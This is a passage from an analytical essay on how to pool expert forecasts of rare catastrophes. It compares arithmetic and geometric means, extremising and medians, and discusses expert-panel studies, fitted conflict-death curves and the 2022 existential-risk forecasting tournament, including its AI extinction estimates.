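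The philosopher Toby Ord gives a starker example, in which two surveyors estimate the chance that a rented house will collapse tonight. One says 50% and the other says one in 10 trillion. The house is too dangerous to sleep in if the first surveyor might well be right, but the geometric mean of the odds is about one in 3 million, which would make it seem safe.

Sevilla objects that the arithmetic mean barely changes when a low forecast becomes much lower. Suppose an outsider says 10% and a better-informed insider says 0.1%. If the insider says 0.01% instead, the mean falls only from 5.05% to 5.005%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 1.04% to 0.33%. But if the insider is better informed, the two forecasts should not have equal weight under either rule. If they do deserve equal weight, the small change in the mean is correct, because nearly all the expected harm comes from the possibility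 that the outsider is right.

The arithmetic mean can still be much too high when forecasts differ because of error. Suppose the true chance is 0.1%, and two people answer 1% and 0.01%, each wrong by a factor of ten. The arithmetic mean is five times too high, while the geometric mean of odds is almost exactly right. A few people who write 1% when they mean "very unlikely" can also make a large panel's arithmetic mean much too high.

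The mean also has to use probabilities for the whole period of interest. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of a catastrophe at 10% a year and another at 0.1% a year, both constant. Over a century, the first forecast implies a probability above 99.9% and the second 9.5%, with a mean of 55%. Averaging the annual risks to 5.05% and then compounding them would give 99.4%, which is too high because each year without a catastrophe makes the lower forecast more credible, so the pooled annual risk should fall over time.

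### Pooling odds when new evidence arrives

The main theoretical argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether forecasts are pooled before or after the experts update on shared evidence. Suppose the two experts who said 10% and 1% both see a report that they consider ten times as likely to appear if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each multiplies their odds by ten, and their probabilities rise to 53% and 9%. Taking the geometric mean of their new odds gives a pooled probability of 25%. Pooling the original forecasts first and then multiplying the pooled odds by ten also gives 25%.

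This property is called external Bayesianity, and Christian Genest proved in 1984 that only geometric pooling has it. The arithmetic mean with equal weights gives 31% if the experts update before their forecasts are pooled, but 37% if the pooled forecast of 5.5% is updated instead.

Supporters of the arithmetic mean reply that the report should also change each expert's weight. The expert who said 10% thought such a report more likely in advance, by a ratio of 1.9 to 1.09, and so has gained credibility. Raising that expert's weight from 50% to 64% makes the mean of the updated forecasts 37%, the same result as averaging first and then updating. The arithmetic mean is therefore consistent as long as the weights change with the evidence, so the updating argument against it is weaker than it first appears. Geometric pooling requires the weights to stay fixed even when one expert has predicted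 the evidence better than the other.

Neither rule works if each forecaster has a different part of the evidence. Ord imagines three players who each receive one of three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, with the highest card winning. The first two players each look at their own card and put the third player's chance of winning at 50%. Neither can have the king, so the third player is certain to win, yet every kind of average gives 50%. To combine such forecasts correctly, someone has to know the evidence behind them.

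### Extremising

Extremising is an attempt to correct for this by raising the pooled odds to a power k greater than 1, which pushes the forecast away from 50%. The reasoning is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence and is therefore too cautious. With k = 1.5, a pooled forecast of 40% becomes 35%, and one of 10% becomes 3.6%. Very small probabilities shrink by a much larger factor. The geometric mean for London would drop from one in 5,000 to one in 360,000.

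Raising pooled odds to a power above one can push the forecast of a rare catastrophe in the wrong direction. It moves a forecast further from 50%, but separate pieces of evidence justify moving it further from the probability everyone would have given without them, which for a rare event is far below 50%. Suppose two analysts start from a base rate of 0.1%, and each finds independent evidence that multiplies the odds of the event by ten. Each will say about 1%, and their combined evidence justifies about 9%. Squaring their pooled odds would give 0.01%, which is about 900 times too low.

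A more complicated version of extremising moves the forecast away from a historical base rate rather than from 50%. This version would give the correct 9% in this example, but it requires a reliable base rate, which the worst catastrophes don't have. Sevilla is more hesitant to recommend it than the simple version.

The best value of k is also uncertain. Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014) found that it lay between about 1.2 and 3.9 in their data. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden (2021) derived a value of about 1.73, which gives the best worst-case performance under certain assumptions about how the forecasters' information overlaps. Applying either result to a panel on extinction would first require showing that its members are too cautious in the same way.

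### Medians and trimming

The median's main advantage is that no single person can move it far. If the forecaster who gave London a 1% chance had said 50% instead, out of carelessness or to alarm the public, the arithmetic mean would have risen from 0.2% to 7.2%. If the most confident forecaster had said one in 10²⁰, the geometric mean of odds would have dropped from 0.02% to 0.0004%, and an answer of exactly zero would have made it zero. The median would have stayed at 0.1% in all three cases.

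This also means that a minority with good reasons for alarm has little effect on the median. If the three forecasters who gave the highest probabilities for London had seen preparations for a launch and all said 50%, the median would still have been 0.1%, while the arithmetic mean would have been more than 21%.

Trimming is a compromise, but in a panel of seven it removes two of the forecasts. Sempere suspected that dropping the extremes had removed the least accurate answers, which is plausible for the forecast of one in 100 million but less obvious for the forecast of 1%. London's escape does not show that 1% was too high, because London would probably have escaped even if that forecast had been correct.

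### Tests on resolved questions

The geometric mean of odds has done well in tests. Satopää and colleagues compared several rules on 69 geopolitical questions with about 1,300 forecasters. By the Brier score, the geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. Extremising improved it further, but the researchers chose the amount of extremising after seeing the outcomes. In an earlier experiment, David Seaver (1978) found little difference between the geometric mean of odds and the arithmetic mean, using 100 trivia questions and 11 groups of four people.

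A commenter on Sevilla's work ran a larger test on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. Half of the questions had at least 78 forecasters. The scores below weight every forecaster equally, and lower scores are better.

| Rule | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.438 |
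| Geometric mean of odds, extremised with k = 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.430 |

Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the scores more than changing the rule did. Extremising with k = 2.5 made them worse. A later attempt with k = 1.5 came out ahead on recent questions, but a value chosen with hindsight usually looks good. When the commenter repeatedly chose the best k for the previous 100 questions and applied it to the next ones, the result was almost indistinguishable from the plain geometric mean.

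Metaculus users tended to overestimate the chance that the events they were asked about would happen. This may explain part of the geometric mean's success, since it gives lower probabilities. Those lower probabilities would be a disadvantage on a panel that underestimates rare dangers.

More seriously, these tests contain almost no evidence about very small probabilities. Seaver's forecasts were between 5% and 95%, and Samotsvety pointed out in 2022 that Metaculus did not accept forecasts below 1%. Six of the seven forecasts for London would have been too low to enter. Even on a website that accepted them, if 847 independent events each had a 0.1% chance of happening, there would be a 43% chance that none happened.

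Neyman and Roughgarden also showed that the choice of pooling rule is related to the choice of scoring rule. Suppose one expert says 10% and another says 50%, and without pooling we would pick one of them at random. The arithmetic mean, 30%, guarantees the largest improvement over a random pick under the Brier score, while the geometric mean of odds, which gives 25%, does so under the logarithmic score. Neither score measures expected harm, so this result does not settle which pooling rule to use for catastrophes.

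### Sevilla's guidance

Sevilla recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default for combining people's considered views. After reading Neyman and Roughgarden's argument, he tentatively added extremising to this default. He recommends the arithmetic mean for models whose assumptions exclude each other, since at most one can be right. He also advises publishing the number of forecasts and their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, so readers can see the spread.

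He points out that the two means usually differ by less than 3 percentage points when the individual forecasts are between 10% and 90%, and that such a gap is unlikely to matter in a cost-benefit analysis. This is reasonable for moderate probabilities, but for a catastrophe, the ratio between the two pooled forecasts matters more than the difference. The London forecasts differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, but the expected deaths differ by a factor of ten.

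Deciding which of Sevilla's two cases applies is harder. Forecasters usually base a considered view of a nuclear war or a pandemic on some model of how it could happen, and panel members may disagree because their models are incompatible. Where that is the main reason for the spread, Sevilla favours the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is more suitable if the forecasters broadly share a model and differ because of noise in their judgments. Few published panels include enough of the members' reasoning to tell, so anyone who reports a pooled probability should give both means along with the individual forecasts.

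### "Dissolving AI Risk"

The main estimate in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a contest essay by the health economist Alex Bates, depends on the pooling rule. It is the chance that an out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people at most tasks, will cause a catastrophe if someone builds one. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in the subject, 14 of whom described themselves as experts to some degree. They gave probabilities for six steps, adapted from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, that must all happen for the catastrophe to occur. For example, safe systems must be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use, and an AGI must gain enough power to disempower nearly all of humanity.

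Pooling the answers to each step with the geometric mean of odds and multiplying the six results gives 18.7%. When Bates asked for the overall probability directly, the pooled answer was 23.2%.

Bates then used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to the number of alien civilisations. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The geometric mean of odds of the 5,000 products is 1.6%, and about half of the products are below 3%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

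The same rule therefore gives 18.7% if pooling comes before multiplication and 1.6% if it comes after. One very low answer makes a whole product low, and high answers can't make up for it because no probability exceeds 100%. Low products are common as a result, and they greatly lower a geometric mean. The order hardly affects the arithmetic mean, which is 9.65% across the 5,000 products and 9.74% if each of the six steps is averaged before multiplying.

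Critics objected that an average over possible worlds has to be arithmetic. If a fair coin decides whether we face a 1% risk or a 49% risk, the overall risk is 25%, but pooling by the geometric mean of odds gives 9%. In the essay's own simulation, about 5% of the worlds have a risk of at least 50%, and these worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk. If the simulation describes the worlds we might be in, the overall risk cannot be 1.6%.

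Another objection is that randomly mixing different people's answers makes sense only if a person's optimism about one step is unrelated to their optimism about the others. Suppose one person gives each of the six steps a 10% chance and another gives each 99%. Their overall probabilities are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. If a computer mixes their answers step by step, the mean drops to 2.6%, because most combinations include several answers of 10%. When Bates kept each respondent's answers together, the arithmetic mean rose from 9.65% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean of odds from 1.6% to 2.3%.

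Bates replied that the correlations between steps were too weak to overturn the main finding, given uncertainty that spans orders of magnitude. Bates only weakly preferred the geometric mean, accepted the arithmetic mean as defensible, and considered any single number misleading. The essay's main point was that low-risk and high-risk worlds call for different strategies. In Bates's analogy, a homeowner who believes there is a 10% chance of fire each year learns that the chance is 50% for houses wired by one bad electrician and 1% for all others, so the homeowner should find out who did the wiring.

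That is a good argument for research into which world we are in. But until the homeowner knows, the fair price of insurance depends on the arithmetic mean, and so does the expected harm from AGI.

The survey alone also cannot show that we probably live in a low-risk world. A respondent who answers 50% for a step may think it really is a matter of chance, or may be unsure whether it is almost certain or almost impossible. These beliefs imply very different distributions of risk, but the survey records both as 50%. The simulated distribution also depends heavily on a few answers. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers for each step, the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

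## Combining whole distributions and rival models

A forecast of how many people a disaster might kill is a probability distribution, so a panel that makes such forecasts needs a way to combine distributions as well as single probabilities. Fat tails make this hard. If the losses have a fat tail, much of the expected harm comes from extreme values, which is a reason to use the mean. But people's errors can have a fat tail too, and then one wild estimate can ruin the panel's mean. The panel can't tell from an extreme estimate alone whether it reflects a real possibility or a mistake.

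### How wrong expert estimates can be

The mathematician Roger Cooke has collected data from panels in which experts estimate quantities in their own fields. Each expert gives a median and a 90% range (the 5th to the 95th percentile). The organisers include some questions whose answers they know or will soon learn, to measure the experts' accuracy.

Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, analysed 40 panels with 698 experts and 10,189 forecasts on 586 such questions. He measured the relative error of each expert's median, |f − r|/r, where f is the forecast and r the true value, and plotted the average error as he added forecasts. This running average never settled, as it soon would with thin-tailed errors, because ever larger errors kept appearing. It also failed to settle when he averaged each panel's medians before calculating the errors.

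*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) used a different set of 49 panels to compare ways of reducing a panel's answers to one number. Averaging the experts' medians gave a mean relative error of about 1,472. Averaging their whole distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result reduced the error to 3.8. Giving more weight to experts who had done well on the test questions reduced it further, to 2.2.

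The figure of 1,472 is a poor guide to the error on a typical question, because relative error is unstable when the true value is close to zero. In the 40 larger panels, the error from averaging medians was even higher, at 23,221, and one panel's average was about eight orders of magnitude away from a tiny true value. A single forecast ten million times too high is enough to produce a mean error of 17,000 over 586 questions. Dividing by small numbers can also create a fat tail where there was none. If true values r are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 1/r follows a power law with an exponent of 1. Cooke therefore repeated the test without true values below 0.1, and the running average still grew. Excluding small values helps, but the cut-off depends on the units, since 0.1 kilometres is 100 metres.

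Cooke and his co-authors also made a comparison that is less sensitive to extreme errors. For each question, they divided the error from averaging medians by the error from another method, then took the geometric mean of these ratios. By this measure, the errors from averaging medians were 1.46 times as large as those from equal weighting of distributions, and 1.65 times as large as those from performance weighting. Averaging medians is therefore usually somewhat worse than these methods, and occasionally much worse.

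For one of the questions, for example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella*. The true number was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, while the medians of both combined distributions were close to 200.

The combined distributions do better because the last step is to take a median, which a few high answers barely move. This advantage disappears when estimating expected harm, which is a mean. The mean of an average of distributions is the average of the experts' means, so one expert with a greatly exaggerated tail can make it far too high. Cooke's results are good evidence for combining distributions to forecast a typical value, but they do not show that the mean of a combined distribution is accurate.

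Relative error is also a poor test for forecasts of disaster. If the quantity cannot be negative, an underestimate has an error of at most 1, while an overestimate can have an error of any size. Someone who answered zero to every question would have a mean error of 1 and would beat even performance weighting.

### Can better experts fix the tail?

Performance weighting depends on two scores. One measures how closely the true values match an expert's stated probabilities. For example, 5% of them should fall below the expert's 5th percentiles and 5% above the 95th. The other score rewards narrow ranges. On the first score, Cooke and colleagues would reject about three quarters of the 530 experts as statistically inaccurate at the 5% level.

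To test whether the differences between experts were due to luck, researchers shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel 1,000 times. The real panel's average accuracy score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 panels, whereas luck alone would produce two or three such panels. Performance weighting also beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 panels on questions not used to set the weights.

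These tests cover the middle of the distribution much better than the far tail. Panels average about 14 test questions, so a perfectly calibrated expert should expect less than one true value above their 95th percentile. The score also doesn't reflect how far beyond that percentile the losses might go.

Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, advises analysts not to combine experts' point estimates by any method. He finds that larger and more diverse panels make combined point estimates worse, but improve statistical accuracy when members give distributions. The evidence against large panels is not strong, because the correlation between panel size and error in the 2025 paper is only weakly positive, and panels of different sizes answered different questions.

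### Averaging the mean and the median

One compromise is to average a panel's mean and median. Lobo and Yao (2025) propose this in *Fat Tails in Human Judgment*, after examining more than 169,000 estimates and forecasts in 73 data sets. They fitted a family of symmetric curves to the differences between individual judgments and the consensus. A shape parameter of 2 gives the bell curve, and 1 gives the double exponential, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Most of the data sets had a shape parameter between 0.9 and 1.6.

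These tails are fatter than a bell curve's but thinner than a power law's. The chance of a deviation of more than four standard deviations is about one in 16,000 on a bell curve and one in 290 on a double exponential. On both curves, however, the probability eventually falls much faster than on any power law, and the mean is always finite.

In a large panel with independent errors, the mean is the best estimate if errors follow a bell curve, and the median is best if they follow a double exponential. The median's variance is 57% higher than the mean's under a bell curve, while the mean's variance is double the median's under a double exponential. Averaging the mean and median gives a variance only 14% above that of the better estimate in the first case and 25% above it in the second, so the average is a sensible choice for someone who doesn't know which curve applies.

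The rule is less suitable for death tolls that range over several orders of magnitude. Suppose five experts estimate a toll at 1,000, 3,000, 10,000, 30,000 and 1 million. The median is 10,000 and the mean is about 209,000. The rule averages these two figures to give about 109,000, nearly all of which comes from the highest estimate. An extreme answer has half as much influence on this result as on the mean, whether or not the answer is credible.

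When errors have a true power-law tail, an average of any sort may be the wrong summary. Robert Bordley, in a response to Cooke, considers experts whose errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but has a tail exponent of 1. Combining their forecasts by Bayes' rule can give a curve with several peaks. Suppose two equally reliable experts answer 0 and 10, with an error scale of 1. If their errors followed a bell curve, the midpoint of 5 would be the most likely value. With independent Cauchy errors, each expert's own answer is almost seven times as likely as the midpoint, because one large error is more probable than two moderate ones. If a third expert then answers 1, a value of 0.5 becomes about 58 times as likely as 10, so the isolated answer keeps only a little of its weight.

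### Averaging probabilities or averaging quantiles

Analysts commonly average distributions in two ways. They can average the probabilities the experts assign to exceeding each possible loss, or they can average the losses the experts give for each percentile, which is called averaging quantiles. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) show in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* that both methods give the same mean, but that averaging quantiles always gives a lower variance.

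Cooke and his co-authors illustrate the difference with two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging their percentiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range and overlaps with neither. Averaging their probabilities gives a forecast that spans 0 to 11. If a value of 10 or more means disaster, averaging the probabilities puts the chance of disaster at nearly one half, compared with less than 5% from averaging the percentiles.

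The effect on a fat tail is less obvious. Suppose one expert uses the Pareto distribution from the earlier example, with a minimum of 1 and a tail exponent of 1.1, and a second uses a thin-tailed exponential distribution with the same median, 1.9. The table also includes a third method, averaging the logarithms of the quantiles, which may seem natural when losses span many orders of magnitude.

| Forecast | Mean loss | Chance of a loss above 100 | Chance of a loss above 1,000 |
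|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with the fat tail | 11 | 0.63% | 0.050% |
| Expert with the thin tail | 2.7 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Average of probabilities | 6.9 | 0.32% | 0.025% |
| Average of quantiles | 6.9 | 0.32% | 0.024% |
| Average of the logarithms of quantiles | 3.6 | 0.10% | 0.0011% |

All five forecasts have the same median. Both ordinary averages keep about half of the fat tail. Averaging logarithms instead removes most of it and, far into the tail, roughly doubles the tail exponent, from 1.1 to 2.2.

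The ordinary averages of probabilities and of quantiles can differ more in a larger panel. Suppose one of n experts has a power-law tail with exponent α and the others have thin tails. Averaging probabilities keeps 1/n of that expert's exceedance probability. Averaging quantiles divides the expert's extreme losses by n, so the average reaches x only where the expert's own curve reaches nx, which keeps a fraction n^(−α) of the exceedance probability. With ten experts, averaging probabilities keeps 10%, while averaging quantiles keeps 8% if α is 1.1 and 1% if α is 2. If α is below 1, averaging quantiles keeps more of the tail than averaging probabilities does.

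Taking the median can remove the fat tail altogether. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proposes taking the median of the experts' probabilities at each value, and shows that the result is better calibrated than an average of the probabilities when the experts are independent and well calibrated. But if a third expert joined the two in the table and gave the same thin-tailed curve as one of them, the median would be that curve, and the mean loss would be 2.7.

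The evidence on ordinary questions is mixed. Lichtendahl and his co-authors found that averaging quantiles gave better forecasts of economic growth and inflation in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) tested the method on the 49 expert panels and rejected its statistical accuracy at the 5% level in 28 of them. Equally weighted probabilities were rejected in two panels and performance weighting in three, about as many as chance would produce. These findings are compatible, because economic forecasters work from much the same data and may differ mainly in where they centre similar curves, while experts on less familiar quantities can give ranges that don't overlap. Panels on catastrophe are more like the second group, which is a reason to average probabilities.

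### Fitting a hundred curves to conflict deaths

The same problem arises when the rival forecasts come from statistical models instead of people. In *Can a war cause human extinction?*, Vasco Grilo took yearly combatant deaths from 1816 to 2014 and assumed that as many civilians had died. Grilo divided the totals by world population, kept the worst 10% of years, and fitted 111 types of distribution to the death rates in those years. Grilo then calculated the chance under each distribution that war would kill everyone in a given year.

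The median annual chance of extinction across the 100 best-fitting curves was 6.4 × 10^(−14), or about one in 16 trillion. But among 102 curves that fitted almost equally well by Grilo's measure, the chance ranged from zero to 15.7%. A power law gave 0.0122%, close to the 0.0124% implied by an earlier estimate from Stephen Clare, a researcher on war between great powers.

The data are too sparse to settle such differences. The worst 10% of the 199 years is only about 20 years, and the only 12 years with more than a million combatant deaths all fell during the two world wars. So the curves largely describe how the deaths in those two wars were spread over time.

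In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, Grilo repeated the exercise with a longer record, from 1400 to 2000, that includes civilian deaths. These are the annual probabilities that conflict kills at least a given share of humanity:

| Curve or summary | 1% of humanity | 10% of humanity | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the curves | 0.52% | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of the curves | 1.35% | 0.70% | 0.59% |
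| 95th percentile of the curves | 7.2% | 5.9% | 4.9% |
| Power law | 0.64% | Almost 0 | 0 |
| Generalized Pareto | 1.84% | 0.25% | 0.035% |

For a population of 8 billion, the mean implies 47 million expected deaths a year from extinction alone, and the median implies none. Estimates from individual curves are also unstable across data sets. In the first data set, the generalized Pareto curve had an upper limit and gave extinction zero probability, while the power law gave one of the higher probabilities. In the second, the power law gave extinction zero probability.

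Some of the zero estimates are plainly too low. In the first analysis, the median of the ten best curves puts the probability of a year in which war kills 1% of humanity at zero. Yet the worst year in the second data set reached 0.99%. That figure is uncertain, because it comes from the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century, and Grilo scaled up the recorded deaths by a factor of more than ten to allow for missing records, relying on a rough guess by Peter Brecke, who compiled the data. Still, the fact that a curve fitted to two later wars ends before reaching a loss of that size is not a good reason to treat such a loss as impossible.

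### The dispute over the mean and the median

Several readers of the first analysis objected to Grilo's use of the median. Ryan Greenblatt argued for something close to the arithmetic mean, with roughly equal weights for models that are equally credible at the start and fit the data about equally well. Grilo had rejected the mean because outliers affect it strongly, but Greenblatt thought that sensitivity was appropriate here because low-probability tail outcomes do depend on outliers.

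Jaime Sevilla, whose guidance on pooling was cited by Grilo, saw the intuitive case for the median but also preferred the mean. He thought the spread of answers showed that most of the uncertainty came from the possibility of a fat tail, so the priority was to rule that possibility out.

In comments on *Can a war cause human extinction?*, Clare accepted that his own estimate had been too high but thought Grilo had overcorrected, and favoured using either the mean or the geometric mean. Grilo replied that the geometric mean is always zero here because the best-fitting curve gives zero.

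Grilo agreed that the models are mutually exclusive, which in theory favours the mean, but used an example to defend the median in practice. The 33 best-fitting curves all gave an annual extinction risk below one in 10 trillion. The 34th gave 0.0219%, which raised the mean to 0.00064%, an increase of almost eight orders of magnitude. Grilo thought one model among 34 should not have so much influence and perhaps deserved almost no weight.

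That may be true of a particular model, but "almost no weight" is a strong claim here. Even with a credence of one in a million, the 34th curve would contribute over 2,000 times the risk that any of the other 33 estimates. To make its contribution as small as theirs, Grilo would have to be confident, at odds of more than 2 billion to one, that the curve was wrong. About 20 years of data cannot justify such confidence, and neither can the curve's position in a ranking where nearly all the fits are close.

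Greenblatt's equal weights are hard to defend as well. The 111 types of distribution are those in a software library, and the number of fat-tailed ones among them is not evidence about war. Adding more thin-tailed distributions would lower the mean, and adding more fat-tailed ones would raise it. The median also depends on the list, and in the first analysis it is zero until the list includes at least 84 distributions.

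A better response to an implausible model is to lower its weight by an amount that the evidence supports. Grilo gives one reason to lower the power law's weight. A fitted curve can give an extinction risk as high as the power law's 0.0122% a year only if war kills everyone in at least 14.8% of the years in which it kills a tenth or more of humanity. Grilo considers that share far too high. Clare called it high, "though perhaps not ludicrously high", and suggested that his own estimate of extinction risk might be about ten times too high. Grilo replied that the correction should be much larger, because a curve that puts the share at 1.44% gives an annual extinction risk about 1/360 of Clare's.

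The historical record can also lower some of the weights. Grilo notes that an extinction risk of 5% a year would have left humanity almost no chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000. People could not have recorded their own extinction, but they could have recorded a year in which conflict killed 10% of humanity, and the data contain no such year. By Bayes' rule, each curve's weight should be multiplied by the probability it gave to 601 years without one, and the weights then rescaled to sum to one.

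Suppose all the curves in the second analysis start with equal weights. At least half of them give a loss of 10% essentially no chance, so they keep their full weight. If a curve gives such a loss an annual chance of h, its weight is multiplied by (1 − h)^601. Its contribution to the extinction risk is then at most h(1 − h)^601 times its original weight, and h(1 − h)^601 never exceeds 0.061%. The reweighted mean is therefore at most about 0.06% a year, compared with 0.59% before. The record rules out the most extreme curves, but a curve that gives such a loss a 0.01% annual chance keeps most of its weight, because it implies a 94% chance of no such loss in the record.

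### Fitting only the worst years

Grilo responded to the instability in the second analysis by relying more on power laws fitted to ever smaller groups of the worst years. With almost half of all years, the annual extinction risk is near Clare's 0.0124%. With only the 32 worst years, it drops to 9 × 10^(−12). Grilo prefers the lower figure, on the grounds that years further into the tail are more relevant to extinction and that 32 points seem enough for a reliable fit.

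The 32 points are less informative than they appear. They all lie between roughly 0.6% and 1% of the world population, a range of less than a factor of two, and the fit extrapolates from them by a factor of 100. Many may also come from one event, the Thirty Years' War, which lasted from 1618 to 1648 and accounts for the worst years. Clare made the related objection that successive years of one war are not independent. Grilo has a good reason to use yearly shares, since a war that killed 8 billion people over a century would not cause extinction if births replaced them. But the steep drop near 1% may reflect how the deaths in one war were spread over its years rather than a limit on how destructive wars can be.

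Greenblatt added that the same method, applied to two centuries of deaths from asteroids, would give an absurdly low chance of an impact that killed a billion people. Grilo answered that asteroid deaths require a much longer extrapolation than war deaths, and that detailed models also put the annual risk of extinction from asteroids and comets extremely low, at about 2 × 10^(−14). The reply supports the low estimate for asteroids more than it supports the method, because the evidence comes from models of impacts, not from a curve fitted to past deaths.

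Aaron Clauset, whose study of interstate wars found a power law plausible, told Grilo that the measure used to rank the curves does not identify good fits to heavy-tailed data. He added that the largest events are the most subject to chance, so their apparent drop-off is weak evidence about the true curve. He would first test which distributions are statistically plausible, then treat those as an ensemble, estimate the uncertainty in each one's parameters by resampling the data, and calculate the probability of an event of a given size across the ensemble. Even so, he wrote that such calculations for extinction "are fun, but they are not science", and doubted that anyone should trust the results.

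## What panels on existential risk report and how accurate they have been

When curves fitted to past wars differ as widely as Grilo's did, researchers can ask people for forecasts instead. The largest forecasting tournament on threats to humanity took place in 2022, and researchers have used its medians as inputs in later studies. Individual answers ranged from zero to near certainty. Some of the tournament's short-run questions have since resolved, but the results are almost no help in judging the accuracy of its extinction forecasts.

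### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and related subjects. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them online, first with their own group and later with the other. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that most participants spent dozens of hours on the task. It treats the results as the best available estimates of biological catastrophe, while accepting that they may be wrong.

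Participants could earn money for accuracy and for explanations that their teammates found useful. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 until then, so for dates after 2030 FRI used reciprocal scoring, which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had recommended for such questions. Each participant also predicts what the other experts and superforecasters will say, and closer predictions score better. This gives feedback within days, but it rewards knowing other people's opinions, which may be wrong.

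The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. It counted any fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction. The medians for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and those for AI come from a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with FRI. In the AI rows, "experts" means the roughly 30 AI specialists.

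| Outcome by 2100 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' median is about twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe and six times theirs for extinction. With a population of 8 billion, the superforecasters' medians imply at least 144 million expected deaths, with 80 million from the 1% chance of extinction and at least 64 million from the 8% chance of a catastrophe that some people survive. The experts' medians imply at least 592 million. Extinction accounts for more than half of each minimum, even though it is much less likely than a catastrophe with survivors.

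The AI experts' and superforecasters' forecasts differ by a much larger factor for nearer dates. For extinction by AI before 2030, the experts' median was 0.02% and the superforecasters' was 0.0001%, a ratio of 200. The ratio is about 37 for extinction by 2050 and 8 for extinction by 2100.

The experts were not a random sample of their fields. Readers of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. They also noted that about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on extinction risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People willing to spend months discussing extinction may also be unusually open to the idea that it could happen.

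### What the medians hide

Among the 88 superforecasters who estimated the probability of extinction by AI before 2100, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest non-zero one. The 29 AI experts disagreed less, but their estimates still ranged from about one in 1,000 to near certainty, excluding two that were much lower. Across both groups, the middle 90% of non-zero estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

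The averages below are for all participants, excluding answers of exactly zero. Each person's forecast is spread evenly over the 78 years to the end of 2100.

| Annual chance of extinction from | Geometric mean of odds | Median | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 0.014% | 0.029% | 0.165% |
| AI | 0.0055% | 0.013% | 0.120% |
| Nuclear war | 0.00094% | 0.0013% | 0.021% |
| Natural causes other than disease | 0.000047% | 0.000064% | 0.0084% |

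For AI, the arithmetic mean of the annual rates is 9 times the median and 22 times the geometric mean. Annual rates exaggerate the gap somewhat, because someone who thinks extinction is almost certain has a high annual rate but can't give more than 100% for the whole period. The exact mean for the whole period can't be calculated from the table, but it is between about 3.5% and 9%, compared with a median of 1%. If each participant's forecast gets equal weight, expected harm is therefore several times what the median suggests.

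The bottom row shows how much one answer can distort the mean. One participant put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, at 50%, and this answer alone accounts for more than half of the mean for that period. It is almost certainly a mistake, because humans have survived such hazards for some 300,000 years. We have no comparable record for spotting mistaken answers about AI.

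The medians for separate causes also need not sum to the median for all causes together. The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters sum to 0.47%, but their median for extinction from any cause is 1%. Some forecasters may have had other causes in mind, but using medians can produce a gap by itself. Suppose three people each give a 3% chance to a different cause and zero to the other two. The median for every cause is then zero, although all three put the total at 3%. The arithmetic mean for each cause is 1%, and the three means sum to 3%.

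FRI's 95% confidence intervals for the medians can give a false impression of agreement. A reader calculated that, for extinction from any cause, the upper end is only two to five times the lower end, depending on the group. These intervals show how precisely the sample locates the group's median, not how much the members' forecasts differ or how unsure each member is.

Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease. Part of the spread in estimates may therefore come from differences in how fragile participants think the world is, or in how they use small probabilities, rather than in what they know about each threat.

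The people who best predicted others' answers were less worried than average. Among those in the top fifth on this measure, called the reciprocal score, the median chance of extinction by AI was 0.088% for the 16 superforecasters and 0.24% for the five AI experts. If people who are good at predicting opinions are also good at predicting events, this is a reason to prefer the lower forecasts. However, Hadshar notes that superforecasters and experts predicted the experts' answers about equally well. Superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together.

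### Four months of argument

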